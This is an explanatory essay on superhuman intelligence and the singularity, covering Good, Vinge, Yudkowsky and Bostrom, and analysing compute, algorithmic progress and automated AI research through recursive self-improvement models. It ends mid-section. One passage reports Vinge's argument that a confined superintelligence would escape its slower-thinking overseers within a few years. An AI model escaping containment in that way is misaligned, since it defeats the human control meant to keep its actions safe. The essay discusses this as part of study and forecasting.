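# Superhuman Intelligence as a High-Impact, Low-Probability Event, and the Routes to It Beyond Faster Hardware

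## What is meant by superhuman intelligence and the singularity?

Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every domain of interest. It could be a machine, an augmented person, or a group that works well enough as a whole. The technological singularity is the change in human affairs that many writers expect to follow the creation of such an intellect. Researchers disagree widely about whether and when this will happen. Some people who doubt it still treat it as a high-impact, low-probability event, one that seems unlikely but would have effects so large that it may deserve preparation.

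### Good's intelligence explosion

Speculation about machines overtaking people began soon after engineers built the first electronic computers. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that Luke Muehlhauser (2012) includes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. The best-known mechanism for the overtaking came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War. He set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument runs as follows:

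1. Suppose that somebody builds one ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
3. By definition, then, the machine is a better designer than any human being, and it can design a machine better than itself.
4. That successor can do the same in its turn, and so can the one after it. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
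5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument is conditional on the first machine existing, and concerns what would happen next. It also assumes that the first machine can be improved upon and that each improvement does not make the next one prohibitively hard to find. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but did not say how fast it would be. He was more cautious in his separate forecast that somebody would build the machine, which he thought "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

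Good had already sketched how the first machine might come about in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. Good therefore thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978, but no ultraintelligent machine had been built by then or by the end of the century.

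Good's 1962 essay also describes a second route to superhuman intelligence, in case machine intelligence has a ceiling. With such a ceiling, computers would be very useful for retrieving information and translating languages, but gifted people would find their poetry uninspired. The main hope of an explosive development in science and the arts would then lie, he wrote, with "specially bred men and women". He thought a ceiling was unlikely, and added that if there was one, it might last only until the bred geniuses started working on it.

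### Vinge's four routes

In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that entities with greater than human intelligence would soon be created, and listed four ways this might happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge remarked in passing that having several means is "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur".

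People who talk about creating superhuman minds usually picture the computer route. Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification and suspected that they were much easier. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in human beings, so building on human abilities should be simpler than working out what people are and then constructing machines that are all of that. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of one human and one computer into chess tournaments to find out whether the pair could beat either alone. He also noted that every improvement in how people find and share information is a small step toward intelligence amplification, though most of the people making the improvements don't see it that way.

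Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why superhuman intelligence would change the world so much. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests variants by letting them live or die. Humans can simulate such tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run these simulations much faster would surpass humans roughly as much as humans surpass other animals, and some of their work would go into creating even better minds.

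The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also considered that it might never come. Single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. The result would then be very powerful hardware that never "woke up".

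### Moore's law, compute and training

Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which he thought all the routes except biology depended. People usually summarize that improvement as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, the count grows 32-fold in ten years and roughly a thousandfold in twenty. The name is a little misleading, because it describes a pattern in what the industry has managed to make, and no law of physics guarantees it. The pattern also concerns transistor counts, not intelligence or even speed, although people often use the term for any steady exponential gain in computing.

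Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, or, by extension, the chips that supply it. Moore's law describes how chips improve, but a developer can also get more compute by buying more chips or running them for longer.

Training an AI model and running it are different activities with different costs. A modern model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the developer's software repeatedly gives the model examples or tasks, scores its output, and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt scores slightly better. Running the model means applying the finished weights to a new input, such as a user's question. Developers pay for a training run once, and the cost can be enormous. Each later use costs little by comparison, though the total grows with the number of users and with how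 long the model works on each problem. Unlike a person's education, the finished weights can also be copied, because they are a computer file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run ten thousand copies of the model without training it again.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The term "singularity" predates Vinge's use of it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge, who quotes this, thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress rather than the creation of superhuman minds, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. Later writers added other meanings. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a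 strong one.

The school of accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that advances in technology help produce further advances. Its core claim is that change speeds up, so people who expect the coming decades to bring as much change as the past ones will underestimate it. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Neither claim depends on minds smarter than humans, though smarter machines may appear as technology progresses.

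Vinge's idea of the event horizon is that all technology so far has come from human brains, and that once something smarter is at work, the future will be different in kind and stranger than most science fiction. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, and by the same reasoning you would have to be superhuman to know what a superhuman mind will do. The idea requires a smarter mind, but it doesn't require exponential progress or a mind that improves itself.

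Good's intelligence explosion is a feedback loop. If people can use technology to make minds smarter, the smarter minds can make better technology for the same purpose. The strong claim in Yudkowsky's version requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers half of another, one step leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 steps' worth of progress in total, and then the process dies away. If each triggers nine-tenths of another, the total is 10. Above one, the sum has no upper bound, and progress continues until it reaches a physical limit. The loop does not need Moore's law to continue on schedule. Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, point out that it need not run on computers either, since people with computer-augmented brains or altered genes might also drive it.

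Yudkowsky complained that people mix these ideas together. He argued that the three core claims support one another but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast the year 2099 contradicts both the strong event horizon, which holds that such forecasts are impossible, and the strong intelligence explosion, under which progress would outpace the old curve. People still mix the ideas. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, announced that the world was now in the singularity, while also describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description is closer to accelerating change than to what Good described.

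### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people "in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. Deep Blue does not qualify, because it could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else. The definition deliberately leaves open what the intellect consists of, and a mind could meet it without being perfect. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, notes that a superintelligence could not beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. He therefore requires only that, in every cognitive domain, it be either far better than all humans or as good as anything could be.

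One could object that "intelligence" just means resembling clever people. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) try to avoid this objection by defining it as the capacity to steer the world efficiently towards one's preferences across many domains. The definition includes efficiency because, if two systems reach the same result, the one that uses far fewer resources seems more intelligent.

Bostrom later distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. If hardware ran a working copy of a human brain ten thousand times faster than the original, the copy would do more than five years of thinking in five hours. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now. Bostrom's example is an imaginary planet with today's communications and a million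 times today's population, and so a million times as many scientists. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however long they take. It might have an extra faculty that gave it as great an advantage over us as language gives us over chimpanzees.

The forms of superintelligence have different strengths. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading group's discussion guide to Bostrom's work, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a bit faster than one. Groups do best where a job splits into parts. Quality is harder to quantify, but Vinge suggested that speed may not replace it. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He called the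 merely fast kind of intelligence "weak superhumanity" and the other kind "strong". Bostrom thinks the differences between the forms matter less in the long run, since a superintelligence of any form could eventually build the others.

### The claim in three parts

The argument that grew out of the work of Good and Vinge is that a superhuman intelligence could arise in more than one way and gain lasting influence over humanity's future.

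The claim that superhuman intelligence could arise means that people, or the machines they build, could actually take steps that produce an intellect meeting Bostrom's definition. The claim would be false if a ceiling of the kind Good considered held for every route. It does not require an intelligence explosion, because an intellect that emerged from many decades of slow work would also satisfy it.

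The routes discussed today are close to Vinge's four. They are artificial intelligence, genetics, brain-computer interfaces, groups of people or machines, and brain emulation, which Vinge did not list separately. Brain emulation means a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. For the second part to hold, at least two of these routes must be capable of leading to superhuman intelligence. A method that makes people only somewhat more intelligent is not a route in this sense, though it might help someone pursue another one.

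The part about influence is based on the human case. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a magazine's annual question, observes that humanity dominates the Earth because of its brains, not strong muscles or sharp teeth. If that is right, an intellect well beyond the human level might hold a similar position over us. The word "lasting" excludes a temporary advantage, such as a year of unusual profits for the machine's owner.

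A person can accept one part and reject another. Vinge reports that Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman intelligences would soon be available, but believed that people could confine them, examine what they produced, and use it safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner, and argued that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of their own time.

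## How much of the progress depends on faster chips?

In a later version of his essay, Vinge added that even the biological route depends indirectly on better computer hardware, so all four of his routes require it. Kurzweil relied on hardware even more heavily, since he extended long-run trends in computing power to forecast when machines would match and then surpass people. If they are right, anyone who expects chips to stop improving has good reason to doubt that superhuman intelligence will arrive.

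Yudkowsky disagrees. He writes on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". He focuses instead on the possibility that technology will break the upper limit that human brains have set on intelligence, and he counts AI as one of several technologies that might do so.

Muehlhauser and Salamon make a similar point at greater length in their 2012 paper. They do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that better hardware brings better software, or even that AI progress will speed up. They list more hardware among the things that could bring AI sooner, because chips will probably be much more powerful in a few decades even if they improve more slowly than before. But they also list better algorithms, very large datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, growth in the world's scientific effort, the money that companies can earn from AI,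 and the wish to get there before rivals do. Their example of a better algorithm is the chess program Deep Junior, which in 2003 played at about Deep Blue's 1997 level with a hundredth of the computing power.

They also listed obstacles. Moore's law could end. Researchers might already have made the easy discoveries, so each new one takes more work. A disaster could cause societies to collapse and halt research for a long time. Or people might decide they don't want such machines and stop anyone from building them. How much the end of Moore's law would matter depends on how much faster chips contribute compared with everything else. Researchers have since roughly measured several of these contributions.

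Vinge himself thought the strongest argument against the singularity was that, even with enough computing power, people might not know how to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a "Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to the software's maximum effectiveness.

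### Chips, money and time

*Trends in AI* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. At that rate, compute doubles about every five months, compared with every two years under Moore's law. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

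Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute for leading models into three trends. Each year, the speed of the individual chip grew 1.41x (1.36x to 1.48x), the number of chips 1.69x (1.5x to 1.91x), and the length of the training run 1.53x (1.37x to 1.71x), with ranges running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Multiplying the three gives about 3.6x, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI found for training compute in the same analysis, because developers disclose different details about different models. If the factors are compared by their logarithms, which add up to the logarithm of the total, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth, more chips for two-fifths, and longer runs for a third.

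Growth of 1.41x a year means doubling every two years, the same pace as Moore's law. That doesn't prove that the law still holds, because chip designers have also made AI chips faster by specialising them and using less precise arithmetic. A chip can therefore get better at training AI models for a while without gaining transistors at the old rate.

For a company with a fixed budget, the speed of a chip matters less than how much computing each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that this amount has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, or doubled every 1.7 years. But it was nearly flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a trend estimated from a shorter period could be much too low or too high.

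Meanwhile, the cost of training runs has grown 3.5x a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49x annual gain in compute per dollar gives 5.2x more compute a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI observed. The two rates may not cover exactly the same years, but the match suggests that about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, on a log scale, comes from companies spending more, and about a quarter from chips becoming better value.

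### Better algorithms and better data

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a developer can reach the same performance with less compute. If a model needed 300 chips for a month last year and an equally good one needs 100 of the same chips for a month today, efficiency has tripled. These gains are hard to measure because companies change their methods and compute at the same time and publish few details about either.

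*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. For pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, it cites an estimate of about 3x a year from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Two estimates for the whole process of making a model, including the later stages of training, are 3.5x and 10x a year.

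The individual estimates are uncertain too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. Their 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or an efficiency gain of between 1.8x and 6.3x a year. A similar study of image classification found a halving time of nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Tadepalli says that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude across sources, and the lowest he uses is about 1.1x a year.

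Part of the disagreement comes from comparing two kinds of improvement, which no single yearly rate can cover. The first is a reduction in the compute needed for something people could already do, and measuring it gives a modest figure. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found a 44-fold reduction over seven years in the compute needed to match an image classifier from 2012. They warned that this figure might strongly understate progress because it leaves out the second kind, the work that first made a capability possible. Older methods may need an astronomical amount of compute to get the same result, in which case the gain from the first workable method is astronomical too.

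Improvements in data are also hard to separate from improvements in algorithms. Better filtering of training text lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute, so studies usually count it as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time boost, but that companies may be able to keep producing material for later training, such as tasks that a program can score automatically. If Millidge is right, some of the measured algorithmic progress depends on a supply of good data, which could run short even if researchers keep having new ideas.

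### Compute used when a model runs

Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. "Reasoning" models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, do this by writing long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. By one estimate, the switch to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though they cost substantially more to run.

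The effect shows up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, while models without reasoning gained 6.

The cost of running models has also fallen. Epoch AI found that the price for a given level of performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Price cuts can reflect competition or smaller profit margins, so they don't measure efficiency directly. Tadepalli quotes an attempt to separate these causes using the prices of models that anyone can download and run. For a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, hardware improved by about 1.3x a year and algorithms by 3.2x, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5x to 6.8x for algorithms. By these estimates, better hardware contributed about 18% of the combined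 improvement on a log scale. That is lower than its share of the growth in training compute because this comparison includes algorithms.

### A worked example

Suppose that each year chips become 1.41x faster, total training compute grows 5x, and algorithms become 3x more efficient. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then grows 15x a year.

| Factor | Growth in one year | Growth in four years | Share of growth (log scale) |
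|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 4x | 13% |
| More chips and longer runs | 3.55x | 158x | 47% |
| Better algorithms | 3x | 81x | 41% |
| All together | 15x | about 50,000x | 100% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. If chips stopped getting faster tomorrow and everything else continued, effective compute would still grow 10.6x a year. On these assumptions, the end of Moore's law would delay AI by about seven months, because the 50,000-fold increase would take about four years and seven months instead of four years.

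The result doesn't depend much on the exact inputs. Using the 49% gain in performance per dollar instead of chip speed raises the share from 13% to 15%, and assuming algorithms improve 10x a year lowers it to 9%.

The Capabilities Index allows a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues report that a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more points. At that rate, a 1.41x improvement in chips corresponds to about 2.2 points, or 16% of the 14 points that the best models gain each year. As in Vinge's joke, multiplying the hardware only adds to the score. But nobody knows how much a point on this index matters in practice, and a few points at the right level could separate a useful assistant from a system that can run a company. So this pattern doesn't show that the practical returns to compute are shrinking.

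Treating the factors as independent is a bigger weakness in the calculation than the choice of numbers. If computing per dollar stopped improving, a company would have to raise its spending 5x a year, rather than about 3.5x, to keep training compute growing at the same rate. After four years it would be spending 625 times as much as at the start, rather than 150 times. The calculation also assumes that algorithms would improve by 3x a year even if compute stopped growing, and there is evidence against that.

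### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains in efficiency. The earlier study by Ho and colleagues implied that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that was right, undoing the inventions one by one in a modern model should have made the gains disappear.

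They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They changed one component at a time back to an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the inventions they tested, including the Transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the inventions' benefits partly overlap. Adding generous allowances for things they could not test, such as better datasets, raised the total to 76-fold. The estimate by Ho and colleagues was about 290 times larger than this small-model total.

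They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the gap between the two widened as compute grew. At one level of accuracy the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a more demanding level 29 times less. Extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023, the trend implies a 352x gain from switching to early Transformers. Another 3.7x comes from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which also matters mostly at large scale. Everything else they included contributes only 2.6x. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they can explain this way, measured on a log scale.

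This would mean that only developers whose compute was growing quickly could benefit from most of the progress in algorithms. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount today, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in ten years. Cunningham and colleagues put the corresponding yearly rates at 1.5x for small models and 2.5x for the largest. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress as well. Such limits could also stop researchers from discovering good ideas, because an invention that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment.

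They also show that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the algorithm used as the baseline. In one example, a series of ever larger Transformers all use the same recent improvement. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same size stays at twofold. The comparison with LSTMs therefore shows rapid algorithmic progress even though nothing new was invented after the first year.

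Ho and colleagues had looked for an effect of this kind and found little. They tried statistical models in which new algorithms change how quickly performance improves with scale. The estimated changes were very small, and one such model predicted new data about as badly as models with no algorithmic progress. However, they used published results, in which newer AI models are usually also larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of scale. An experiment that holds everything else constant is better suited to the question.

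The largest Transformers in the experiment had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so the estimate for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation. Small changes in the slope change the total a lot. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930x, about twice the present figure, apparently from an earlier version of the same work. Gundlach and colleagues admit that LSTMs might scale better if researchers spent years tuning them, as they did with Transformers. Their study ends in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

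There is some evidence that gains at modest scale have been larger than their results suggest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut by a factor of 700 the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model that is small by current standards. That is about 2.5x a year.

But if Gundlach and colleagues are right and compute gets credit for all of the scale-dependent gains, 88% of the contribution from algorithms in the worked example would move to compute. Faster chips supply about a fifth of the growth in compute in that example, so their share of overall progress would rise from 13% to about 20%. This overstates the role of chips, because the scale-dependent gains also required the invention of the Transformer. Software progress may therefore depend strongly on compute but not very strongly on Moore's law, as long as companies can keep buying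 more chips.

### How long can compute keep growing?

Companies cannot do that forever. Epoch AI reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023. At that rate, if the largest training runs keep growing 5x a year, the share of new chips they need will double every year and be 16 times as large after four years. Companies do have some room to give training runs a larger share, since OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs in 2024 and most of the rest on experiments. But moving all of it into one run would give a one-time tenfold increase and leave no compute for experiments.

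Longer training runs will stop helping sooner. If runs keep getting 1.53x longer each year, a three-month run will become a sixteen-month run within four years, and by the time it ended, its chips and methods would be more than a year out of date. If developers stopped making runs longer, growth in training compute would fall from Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2x a year to about 2.7x.

Electric power limits how much computing a company can do in one place. The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. The biggest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be an increase of about 2.5x in a little over a year, well short of fivefold growth. A developer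 could make up some of the difference by spreading a training run over several sites. Builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and Epoch AI thinks present trends can continue through 2030.

Local opposition could interfere before then. Companies cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects after local pushback in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Over three years the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion.

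Money looks like the harder limit. If costs keep growing 3.5x a year, a $1 billion training run today will be followed by a $150 billion one four years later. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, and outside investors still fund much of their spending. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the industry could "run out of GDP", meaning that the economy would not grow fast enough to support the investment. Very profitable AI could postpone this by letting companies pay for the next round of chips themselves, but even they could not increase their spending 150-fold every four years for long.

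Good data could also become scarce. Ho and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to slow progress, because most new algorithms let developers get more out of the data they have. That argument is weaker if Millidge is right that the improvements credited to algorithms come mostly from better data.

### If spending levelled off

Faster chips would matter much more if AI budgets stopped growing. Training compute would then increase only as chips delivered more computing power per dollar, by about 1.49x a year on the recent trend. If algorithms still improved by 3x a year, effective compute would grow 4.5x a year, and chips would account for just over a quarter of that growth. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress would slow too. At their small-scale rate of 1.5x a year, effective compute would grow only 2.2x a year, with chips supplying half of the growth. An increase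 in effective compute that now takes one year would then take more than three.

Yudkowsky was right that the case for AI doesn't depend on Moore's law, at least for the next several years, as were Muehlhauser and Salamon. Companies have increased their compute faster than better chips alone would allow by buying many more of them, and better algorithms have contributed too. Vinge was right in a broader sense, because the algorithms behind recent progress run on enormous numbers of chips and may improve much more slowly without them. The expectation that transistors will soon stop shrinking is therefore little reason by itself to dismiss superhuman AI. A collapse in investment would be a better reason to expect a slowdown, and progress would then depend heavily on whether chips were still improving.

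These growth rates measure how quickly developers are gaining effective compute. They do not resolve Vinge's objection about software, because it is possible that no amount of compute, organised in the ways people know, would produce a superhuman intelligence.

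## Could AI that does AI research speed up its own progress?

Until recently, human researchers found nearly all the algorithms that made AI more efficient, so companies could speed up the search only by hiring more people or giving them more chips. If AI systems took over the research, better AI would do more research, which would produce better AI, and this cycle would need no new chips to continue. It would be a software-only version of Good's intelligence explosion.

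This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term in several ways. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic uses it to mean a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company says it has not reached this point. Others apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues think could cover almost every technology in history. They prefer to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating while the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. Automating the research would not guarantee this, because progress would slow if the difficulty of making discoveries rose faster than the automated workforce grew.

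### The size of an automated workforce

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism in detail in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

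They also estimate how many researchers the existing chips could replace. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of words, a day. On a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If a researcher's working day takes that many, OpenAI could do the work of 20 million researchers (10¹³ ÷ 500,000). With a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models, and it leaves no chips for paying customers.

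Tadepalli objects to counting researchers this way. He finds it implausible that, as the standard models imply, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues accept that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, but they are more hopeful about the loop. If talent matters that much, they argue, a gain in the quality of AI is worth more than the models suggest.

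### When the loop speeds up

Most analyses use a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A measure the quality of AI software, on a scale where doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let E be the amount of research effort, whether people or AI systems supply it. Then

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra effort buys. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast, and a lower value means that they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given group of researchers can achieve.

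The condition for an explosion follows in four steps:

1. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire them.
2. Suppose AI takes over all of it and the number of chips stays fixed. Because of how we chose the scale, E now rises in proportion to A.
3. Putting A in place of E makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β).
4. Define the returns to research effort as r = λ ÷ β. Then λ = rβ, and the growth rate varies as A^(β(r−1)).

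If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, and each software improvement makes the next come faster. If r is below 1, each improvement slows the next, and if r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. r is easiest to interpret when λ is 1. A^β then grows in proportion to the total research ever done, so each time that total doubles, A doubles r times.

Suppose that β is 1 and that software first doubles 12 months after full automation. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1). If r is 1.2, this factor is 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

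| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Time for twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 273 years |

At r = 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would take about 7.7 years in total. Taken literally, this means software would then be infinitely good. No real process does that, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. The table also shows that an explosion can begin so slowly that an observer would have trouble telling r = 1.2 from r = 1 for the first few years.

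### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. If both triple in a year, r is 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09, which spans the threshold. The interval for reinforcement learning is wider still, from 0.38 to 2.71.

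Other studies give a similar range of estimates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, with values of r from 1 to 4. Tadepalli cites an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

A count of language papers misses work from other fields that language models depend on, such as the computer vision research that contributed a lot to residual connections. So Ho and Whitfill also estimated research effort from OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, compute grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it takes about two-thirds of the research budget, which puts growth in research effort at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, and dividing that by 1.15 gives an r of roughly 0.96. This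 measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, and including it would raise r.

Chan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction. All these estimates come from years when compute was growing very quickly, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains appear only at scale, which makes this a serious worry. With fixed compute, r could be well below its historical value.

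To see what the published values would imply, Chan and colleagues averaged them across the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Each later doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

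The value of λ in this calculation looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though they would probably get in each other's way. But reducing λ to 1 while keeping r the same only lengthens the process from 17 months to about 23. A slower start has a larger effect. If software efficiency improves 3x a year, as the previous section's estimate for pretraining suggests, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the whole process about 29. The result depends far more on whether r is above 1 than on any of these choices.

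### Would research run short of compute?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI increased the supply of ideas a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the ideas might have to wait to be tested. Whether that would stop an explosion depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments, for instance by choosing them better or making them smaller. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

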